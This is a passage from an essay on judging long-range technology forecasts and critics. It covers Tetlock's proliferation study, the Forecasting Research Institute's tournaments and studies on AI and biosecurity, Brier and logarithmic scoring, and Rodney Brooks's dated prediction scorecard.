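Tetlock had also asked some people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score them. In 1988, thirteen people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, thirty-four people answered similar questions and also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as specialists if much of their career had involved the topic or, in 1997, if they had written about it.

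| Topic | Years ahead | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Score for always forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

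All of these scores look good compared with 0.25 partly because most countries did not change, so the no-change forecast is a fairer standard. Both groups beat it over 10 and 25 years, and specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders.

Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier scores for proliferation into a part due to poor calibration and a part due to failure to separate the countries that went nuclear from those that did not. Poor calibration added only 0.002 to the specialists' score and 0.003 to the generalists', while failure to separate the countries added 0.032 and 0.054. Almost all of the specialists' lead therefore came from knowing which countries were more likely to go nuclear. The result for IT professionals and students was similar, with expertise improving the estimates much more than it improved calibration.

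Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), measures only this ability to separate cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gave 60% and 30% to two countries that went nuclear, and 40%, 10% and 10% to three that did not. Pairing each country that went nuclear with each that did not gives six pairs. The forecaster ranked five of them correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC would be the same if the forecaster halved every probability, so it does not measure calibration.

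In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that specialists' AUC for proliferation forecasts fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Both groups did worse on borders, where their AUC fell from 0.86 at five years to about 0.75 at 25.

The forecasts for individual countries suggest how the specialists succeeded. On average, they gave 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75% to India, Pakistan and North Korea, all of which later tested weapons as declared nuclear powers. Generalists gave each of the three 51% to 54%. They gave higher probabilities than specialists did to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the means to build a bomb and reasons to fear their neighbours but did not build one. Political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that generalists relied on a single theory, that threatened states arm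 themselves, while specialists also considered domestic politics and sanctions. If she is right, the specialists succeeded partly because they reasoned like foxes.

When specialists gave proliferation a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists did not raise false alarms to make their subject seem important, which Tetlock and colleagues had thought they might do. This counts against the idea that specialists always exaggerate change in their own fields, although these specialists were forecasting a danger and had no project to promote.

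They may also have been better at the logic of probability. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, the chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts too little. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula, but across both topics specialists had no reliable advantage in this respect. A forecaster who gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years can make the same mistake about the next 25.

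On both topics, a group's average forecast beat the typical individual's, whether the group consisted of specialists or generalists. Averaging helped most over 25 years. On border changes, the generalists' average was slightly better than the specialists'.

Tetlock and colleagues caution against putting too much weight on this evidence. The study was a minor part of a larger project, with few participants and a crude measure of expertise. Forecasters had to answer in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were 0%. They spent roughly a minute on each country. The researchers had chosen slow-moving topics to give forecasters a chance. With enough topics, specialists would also beat non-specialists on some by luck.

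The specialists' lead also rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of doing so, more than the generalists did, and it had not tested a weapon by 2022. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya had all acquired weapons, the specialists' lead shrank but did not disappear. In 1997, proliferation specialists also gave a 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear war would have reversed that result.

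### Where subject knowledge helps

Political scientist Daniel Treisman offered an explanation for the difference between the two topics, and Tetlock and colleagues found it convincing. Expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for people to learn, but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. A country cannot build a bomb without certain materials and engineering, and specialists know how to look for them. Borders change for many reasons that differ from country to country, so a specialist on one secession may have little advantage in forecasting another.

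Forecasts of technology usually mix both kinds of question. A biologist who knows how long mice live and how regulators run trials can make a sound estimate of the earliest date an ageing drug could arrive, but may have no special insight into whether somebody will find a new route or whether a government will pay for many attempts at once. This would explain why specialists can be right about an obstacle and wrong about how long it will last. Scored tournaments on AI and biology test more directly whether specialists have an advantage on such questions.

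Where causes are regular, specialists may be able to pass on much of what they know. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might capture most of the specialists' judgment about proliferation, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether sanctions or alliances could change its mind. They propose giving generalists such a checklist in a tournament running from 2024 to 2049. If generalists with the checklist matched specialists, subject knowledge would still matter, but forecasters would not need a career in the field to use it.

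Estimates centred closer to the truth are also valuable even when the specialists who make them are badly calibrated, because other people can correct the calibration. In the earlier example, the specialist's range extended 8 points on each side and contained the truth 40% of the time. Anyone who knew this record could make the range 2.25 times as wide and raise the hit rate to 90%. The corrected range would still be half as wide as a well-calibrated novice's, and changing the width of the novice's range would not make its centre as accurate as the specialist's.

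But the correction requires a record of earlier forecasts. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology contrasts Tetlock's experts, "whose confidence should be discounted", with Murphy and Winkler's weather forecasters, who know how much they know. According to the essay, nobody can tell which of these a given group of analysts resembles unless the analysts state their confidence explicitly and somebody checks it against events. Readers therefore cannot make the correction for a critic such as Linden, who gave no probabilities.

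## Scored forecasts about AI and biology: specialists against generalists

If Treisman is right, specialists should forecast a technology best when its progress depends on regular causes that outsiders don't know about. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions about AI, biology and energy. Enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the two groups.

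### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another Institute post reverses the two numbers, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because Williams also reports that 89 completed the opening survey.

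*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists, and finally joined mixed groups to debate the questions and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so haste explains their errors less easily than it might explain those of the officials who gave Friedman quick, intuitive answers.

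Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. The Institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Williams therefore warns against treating the 14 as representative of their field.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the best group would beat about 57% of the worst group, where 50% would mean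 no difference.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Participants' knowledge, their forecasting skill or the time they put in could explain that lead.

### Opposite errors about AI and climate technology

The groups' overall scores were nearly equal, but there was a consistent difference between them. The AI questions covered scores on three tests and the year in which an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome for these questions, and each group's median forecast for 2024 for the climate questions.

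| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | Happened |
| MMLU (school and university exams) | 25% | 7.2% | Happened |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | Happened |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
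| Carbon dioxide captured from the air | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On the four AI outcomes, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. If each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for specialists and about 0.82 for superforecasters. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

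These four misses are weaker evidence than four separate mistakes would be. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four happening was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. But the same improvements in AI systems raised performance on all four. If the outcomes had been certain to happen together or not at all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake about AI that showed up four times.

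On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. The specialists forecast 60 times as much carbon dioxide capture as actually occurred, and the superforecasters forecast 32 times as much. Hydrogen cost more than twice what the specialists had expected and about two-thirds more than the superforecasters had expected.

In every row of the table, the superforecasters expected less progress than the specialists. Their caution made their forecasts worse on AI and better on climate technology, so it is hard to call it a skill or a fault. Looking at only one of these fields would give a misleading picture of which group forecasts technology better. Neither group could tell which technology would move faster than expected and which would move slower.

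The table is also evidence against the scientists' claim that specialists are more cautious than other people, since the specialists made bolder forecasts than the generalists on both AI and biology. This fits the view that specialists are optimistic about their own fields, although on AI they were not optimistic enough.

Participants in 2022 might have noticed that an AI company can train a better model within months, while a hydrogen or carbon-capture plant takes years to build and needs a buyer for what it produces. Forecasters also had a recent warning about AI. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU had turned out in mid-2022 to be much too low, with the true scores far out in the upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible.

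### Simple rules and long-run risk

Individual participants, whether specialists or superforecasters, failed to beat either the no-change forecast or a rule that continued the current trend. In Tetlock's 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders, by contrast, both groups beat the no-change forecast over the longer periods. The Institute explains that many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change forecast but not over the trend.

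The trend rule's success over a period of less than three years gives some support to futurists such as Kurzweil, who extrapolate trends while their critics point to obstacles. Over decades, however, obstacles have more time to slow a trend, as they did with the rise in record life expectancy.

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about the distant future than about 2025. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Specialists in biological risk gave a median probability of 1.01% that natural or engineered pathogens will drive humanity to extinction by 2100, more than eighty times the superforecasters' median of 0.012%. However, only seven of these specialists answered the final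 survey. Williams found that the two groups' forecasts of particular dangers, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, were fairly close. She suggests that the specialists may have had other dangers in mind, or that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates of particular dangers.

The Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions and small differences in accuracy between the groups, a modest link could easily have gone undetected. But these scores don't support the claim that better forecasters worry less, or more, about long-run risks, and they don't show which group to trust about 2100.

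Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong. They found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If that explanation is correct, people are least careful with the forecasts that matter most for transformative technology.

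The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### Biologists forecast AI's score on a virology test

The tournament's resolved questions were a poor test of biologists' knowledge, because the biological ones were mainly about weapons. For a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The specialists were more experienced than those in the tournament; 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

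The Institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the summary of the full study. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team.

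The mistake mattered because respondents thought this ability would be dangerous. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. A government that relied on these forecasts would have planned for the danger several years too late.

Specialists and superforecasters both expected the wrong decade, so neither knowledge of biology nor a record of good forecasting was enough. They mostly lacked knowledge of how quickly AI was improving. The study had no separate group of AI researchers, so it can't show whether they would have done better. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave AI progress higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but these were still much too low.

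A median date after 2030 also does not prove that a forecaster was overconfident, because someone who expected the match in 2032 might still have given it a 10% chance of happening in 2025.

Judging such forecasts early can also bias the results. The survey covered thirteen possible AI abilities, and respondents expected most of them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By 2025, the Institute could confirm that one had arrived and thought it likely that a second had. A forecast that is too late can be shown to be wrong as soon as the event happens, but one that is too early can't be shown to be wrong until its date has passed. Checking a set of ten-year forecasts after one year will therefore reveal only the errors that were too pessimistic about progress. Even if half of the dates are too early and half too late by the same amounts, the first few results will make the forecasters look far too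 cautious.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

An AI system's success on a written test does not show that it can help a beginner do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI provides that help, in a study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks without instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading AI systems. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

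Before the trial's results were known, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts. Hong and colleagues give the rates they had assumed when planning the trial.

| Source of the estimate | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
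|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Researchers planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity specialists' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The actual results were five people out of 76 and four out of 77, and chance could easily have changed such small numbers. Five successes in 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%, so the superforecasters' 8% fits well and the whole sample's 12% is reasonable, but the virologists' 30% is far too high. For the group with AI, the compatible range is about 2% to 13%, and every forecast in the table is above it.

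The superforecasters were closer mainly because they expected novices to fail, but they were no better at judging how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would double the success rate, from 8% to 16%, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of about a third. Too few people finished for the trial to measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core tasks by 32%, with a plausible range from a 31% reduction to more than a doubling. The virologists' implied increase nearly matches this estimate, but the range also includes the superforecasters'.

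The differences between the groups of forecasters were uncertain. Parry and colleagues tested them by calculating the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

| Comparison | p-value, internet only | p-value, internet and AI |
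|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | 0.179 | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters against all specialists | 0.727 | 0.239 |

None of the four comparisons is significant, but these tests compare averages, and a few extreme forecasts can hide a difference between medians. Parry and colleagues drew many random samples from their respondents, and in more than 75% of them superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest. They call this order robust, which seems a little strong if it changed in as many as a quarter of the samples.

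Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 forecasters consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologist among 15 people picked from these 77 would be about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues admit that the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned the same trial, so a mistake about novices that most virologists shared could have made many of their forecasts less accurate.

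### Do experts forget how hard their skills are to learn?

The virologists' forecasts are awkward for the argument that knowing the details makes people cautious. Virologists know the steps in these tasks better than anyone else in the survey, so they should have been the least hopeful about beginners. Instead they were the most hopeful. If the three core tasks were independent and equally hard, a forecast of 30% for all three would imply a success rate of about 67% on each, since

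0.67³ ≈ 0.30

The actual rate of 6.6% corresponds to only about 40% on each.

One hypothesis is that experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. A person who has done a procedure hundreds of times makes many small judgements without noticing them, and may leave them out when imagining a beginner doing it. Outsiders are too optimistic about published methods because they don't see the unwritten skill involved, and specialists could overestimate other people's ability to follow those methods for the same reason. This would resemble Fisher and Keil's finding that people overrate their ability to explain topics from their own field of study.

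The trial's results for growing cells complicate this hypothesis. Hong and colleagues, who planned the trial, expected beginners to find this task difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But 55% of the people without AI succeeded, as did 69% of those with AI. The other two core tasks went much worse than expected. If specialists forget the skills that nobody writes down, beginners should have done surprisingly badly at the task that seemed to depend on those skills most. The virologists may not have expected growing cells to be difficult, though.

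The virologists may also remember accurately what beginners can do but have pictured different beginners. Most beginners they meet are students who chose to study biology and have a supervisor to correct their mistakes. The trial's participants had no teacher, and only half of them came from biological sciences. A virologist who pictured a supervised student might reasonably say 30%. Another possible explanation is that the virologists lacked practice in stating probabilities.

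Researchers could separate these explanations by asking virologists to forecast the success of beginners with and without a supervisor. If they were right about supervised beginners but wrong about unsupervised ones, they would have misjudged the conditions of the trial. If they were too optimistic about both, it would be more likely that they had forgotten what it was like to learn the work. Researchers could also ask them about beginners in an unfamiliar trade, such as plumbing. If virologists were too optimistic about novice plumbers as well, forgetting could not explain that optimism, because they never learned plumbing themselves.

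Biology specialists therefore erred in opposite directions about AI. In the earlier survey they expected AI to take longer than it did to score highly on a written test, and in this one they expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's test scores did not translate into similar success in the trial because experts write the test questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both halves of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. A forecaster who knew AI's exact test scores could still have been badly wrong about the trial.

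Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI systems, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7%, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. They had also seen one another's earlier forecasts, as members of a Delphi panel do, so their close agreement is not good evidence of accuracy. Chance alone could move the result of such a small trial by more than 1.5 percentage points. The forecasters may have expected too much of AI at first, then relied too heavily on a single trial of systems that have since been replaced.

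Learning the results changed their views of the danger much less. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters who had predicted the trial best had given a median of 0.18% before learning the results, not far below everyone else's. As in the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on a question that was resolved early was a poor predictor of their beliefs about a much larger risk.

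### The Institute's panel on AI progress

Since 2025, the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel also surveys superforecasters and the general public to compare the groups' expectations over time. Most of its forecasts are for dates still in the future, but one about programming quickly proved wrong.

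In November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 forecast was at least 19 percentage points too low and AI had reached the level expected for 2030 almost five years early.

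The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. That is probably right, but this test is an unreliable measure of how much. A reader commented on the report that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2's record therefore looked like a jump from one problem to five, but it had solved only two more than the earlier models combined.

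Another survey shows that people can forecast AI progress fairly well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results on several tests:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |

The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but they underestimated progress on the cybersecurity test Cybench by 20 percentage points. On FrontierMath, they seem to have expected rapid progress to continue after o3's sudden jump in December 2024, instead of a return to the earlier, slower pace. These results count against the claim that everyone always underestimates AI, although the two clearest errors were both underestimates.

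The Institute reports that experts and superforecasters on its panel usually give similar forecasts, and that when they disagree, experts tend to expect more progress. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 tournament.

The Institute's test ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. One of the panel's surveys asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

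The Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment disagree about whether AI has already matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Institute's 2026 report, describes several models as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment argues that the comparison is fundamentally flawed and that AI has not matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's own work for clients, though it calls this a small sample. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to think so, and the Institute has some reason to defend a test that it runs. Even if the Institute is right, parity does not settle the question the panel was forecasting, which was when AI would beat the superforecasters' score.

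## How to measure whether a critic was right

Scientists who publish critiques of futurists rarely enter forecasting tournaments, so people usually judge their critiques by whether the technology has arrived. If it hasn't, the critic appears to have been right. But most predicted breakthroughs don't arrive by the predicted date, so someone who knew no science and doubted all of them would also appear right most of the time.

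Suppose that a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a critic gives it 2%. The forecaster therefore gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive, and the critic gave 98%. If it does not arrive, the result favours the critic by a factor of only

0.98 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.09

If a critic gave each of ten independent breakthroughs a 2% chance and a moderate forecaster gave each 10%, the failure of all ten would favour the critic by a factor of only about 2.3. A single arrival would favour the forecaster by 0.10 ÷ 0.02, or 5. Against an enthusiast who gave each breakthrough 60%, every failure would favour the critic by 0.98 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.5. The fact that a breakthrough has not happened yet is therefore good evidence against an enthusiast's estimate, but weak evidence that the critic's estimate was better than a moderate one.

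### How a habitual doubter scores

Suppose that futurists predict 20 breakthroughs by a certain date and 2 of them occur. A critic who doubts everything gave each one 2%, a forecaster who knew only the base rate gave each 10%, and an enthusiast gave each 60%. The critic's Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, is

[2 × (0.02 − 1)² + 18 × (0.02 − 0)²] ÷ 20 ≈ 0.096

The table also gives the scores if 10 of the 20 occur, and the scores of a no-change forecast, which gives every breakthrough 0%.

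| Forecast for each breakthrough | Brier score if 2 occur | Logarithmic score if 2 occur | Brier score if 10 occur | Logarithmic score if 10 occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 0% | 0.100 | Infinitely bad | 0.50 | Infinitely bad |
| Critic: 2% | 0.096 | −0.41 | 0.48 | −1.97 |
| Calibrated forecaster: 10% | 0.090 | −0.33 | 0.41 | −1.20 |
| Enthusiast: 60% | 0.340 | −0.88 | 0.26 | −0.71 |

If 2 of the 20 breakthroughs occur, the critic's Brier score is almost as good as the forecaster's, although the critic's probability was five times too low. The critic also scores much better than the enthusiast, so a reader could mistake habitual doubt for expertise. If each breakthrough has an independent 10% chance, there is a 39% chance that no more than one will occur, and the critic's score is then better than even the forecaster's.

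The logarithmic score separates these two people more clearly. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, and answering 50% to everything gives about −0.69. For the critic it is

[2 × ln(0.02) + 18 × ln(0.98)] ÷ 20 ≈ −0.41

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score gives forecasters the best expected result when they state what they believe, but it penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. If a breakthrough occurs, having forecast 2% instead of 10% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. The logarithmic penalty, which has no maximum, rises from 2.3 to 3.9. Overall, the critic's Brier score is 7% worse than the forecaster's, and the critic's logarithmic score is 26% worse.

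A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, no matter how good their other forecasts are. That seems fair for someone who claimed to have proved the event impossible, but too harsh for someone who rounded 0.4% down to zero.

If 10 of the 20 breakthroughs occur, the enthusiast scores 0.26 and the critic 0.48. Neither changed a forecast or had any idea which breakthroughs would occur. Their ranking depends only on how many do, so a critic who scored well when few breakthroughs occurred may score badly if the pace increases. This is why the superforecasters' caution hurt their forecasts of AI and helped their forecasts of climate technology.

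### Four tests of a critique

A published critique usually contains several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. Suppose that in 2026 a kidney specialist says no patient will live with an implanted artificial kidney before 2036, because blood will keep clotting on the filter. People could test the critique in four ways.

They could use the date of the first such kidney transplant to record how far off the specialist was, as well as whether the specialist was right. A first transplant in 2035 would still prove the specialist wrong, but by much less than one in 2027.

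They could also check whether the obstacle the specialist named was what delayed the device. If engineers solved the clotting problem in 2029 but the company ran out of money, and no patient had the device by 2036, the specialist would have been right about the date for the wrong reason. If clotting delayed the device until somebody found a new coating in 2033, the specialist would have been right about the obstacle but wrong about how long it would last, like the vaccine specialists of 2020. A correct obstacle is better evidence of special knowledge than a correct date, because a habitual doubter has no particular obstacle in mind. But a critic who lists ten obstacles will probably include the one that matters, so critics should say which they consider decisive and what would count as overcoming it.

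If the specialist had called an artificial kidney impossible, a working one would prove the claim wrong, but only an argument from mathematics or physics could prove it right. A sound objection to one method does not rule out the goal, as Rutherford's remark about atomic energy showed. Armstrong and Sotala's classification of predictions about AI separates plans, which claim that a particular method will achieve a goal, from claims that an approach has problems or cannot work.

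Finally, people could compare the critic with a no-change forecast. The improvement is

1 − (critic's Brier score ÷ no-change Brier score)

When 2 of the 20 breakthroughs occur, the critic who gave each one 2% scores about 4% better than the no-change forecast, and the forecaster who gave each one 10% scores 10% better. A specialist who gave 50% to four of the breakthroughs, including the two that occurred, and 0% to the others would have a Brier score of 0.05, which is 50% better than the no-change forecast. This comparison is the best of the four tests for distinguishing knowledge from habitual doubt, but it requires many forecasts with stated probabilities, so it doesn't work for a single essay.

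### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that bases its grants partly on forecasts, wanted to know how far to trust predictions ten or more years ahead. Its review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined attempts to score old forecasts, and the foundation also paid for a new study of at least 400 such forecasts. The review concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from this work, for reasons that apply to critics as much as to futurists.

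Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and it was too high, since the level that year was about 370. A critic's claim that a technology is "nowhere near ready" is as hard to judge as the 1964 forecasts, because "ready" is undefined.

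Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967, someone predicted that about 232 million people aged 14 or over would live in the United States by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources with substantially different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 or over.

Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" do not help much, because people use them for very different probabilities. Readers cannot tell how hard the predictions were, either. Open Philanthropy points out that anyone can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. It suggests comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same time, or with a simple continuation of the trend, but these comparisons are rarely available.

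A critic's record can also mislead when many of the forecasts have not yet come due. Suppose a critic has made five claims about the next five years and fifteen about the years after 2045. After five years the critic may have a perfect record, but only on the five easiest claims. Many of the long-range studies that Open Philanthropy examined seemed to have no definite plan for checking their forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

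People also remember forecasts selectively. According to Open Philanthropy, writers who think long-range forecasting works list old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list embarrassing failures. Judging a complete list avoids this. Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade all 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000 in a well-known book from the 1960s. But the top grade on his scale, as Open Philanthropy quotes it, was for "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized". Judges therefore had to decide how surprising a development would have seemed more than thirty years earlier, which is hard once the development is familiar.

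### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuums, avoids several of these problems. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He keeps his original wording and marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

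In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He also tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of them had come true. Brooks, a specialist who doubted the industry, therefore did much better than the executives, but someone who knew nothing about cars and expected no change would also have been right about those eighteen.

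In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks shortened his tables and gave early verdicts on seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028, because he considered their outcomes certain. Nineteen predictions remain open, including five that he labeled "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050.

Brooks mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. His tables contain about three dozen such dates and only about ten "by" dates. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct whether the event comes one year after the date, fifty years after it, or never. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he marks the prediction as correct, but he also calls it probably "wildly optimistic". Both assessments are fair, but a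 count of correct predictions would include only the first.

Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration. If he was 90% sure of each "no earlier than" date, about one in ten should turn out wrong. A record with no errors would suggest he could have chosen later dates.

Brooks's "by" dates are riskier, because a no-change forecast gets them wrong if the event happens. He predicted more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business was rebuilding its fleet and the other paused its flights for two years. He did better when he predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. Large language models gained that status in 2023. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. A strict judge could mark the prediction wrong,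 since language models are a product of deep learning.

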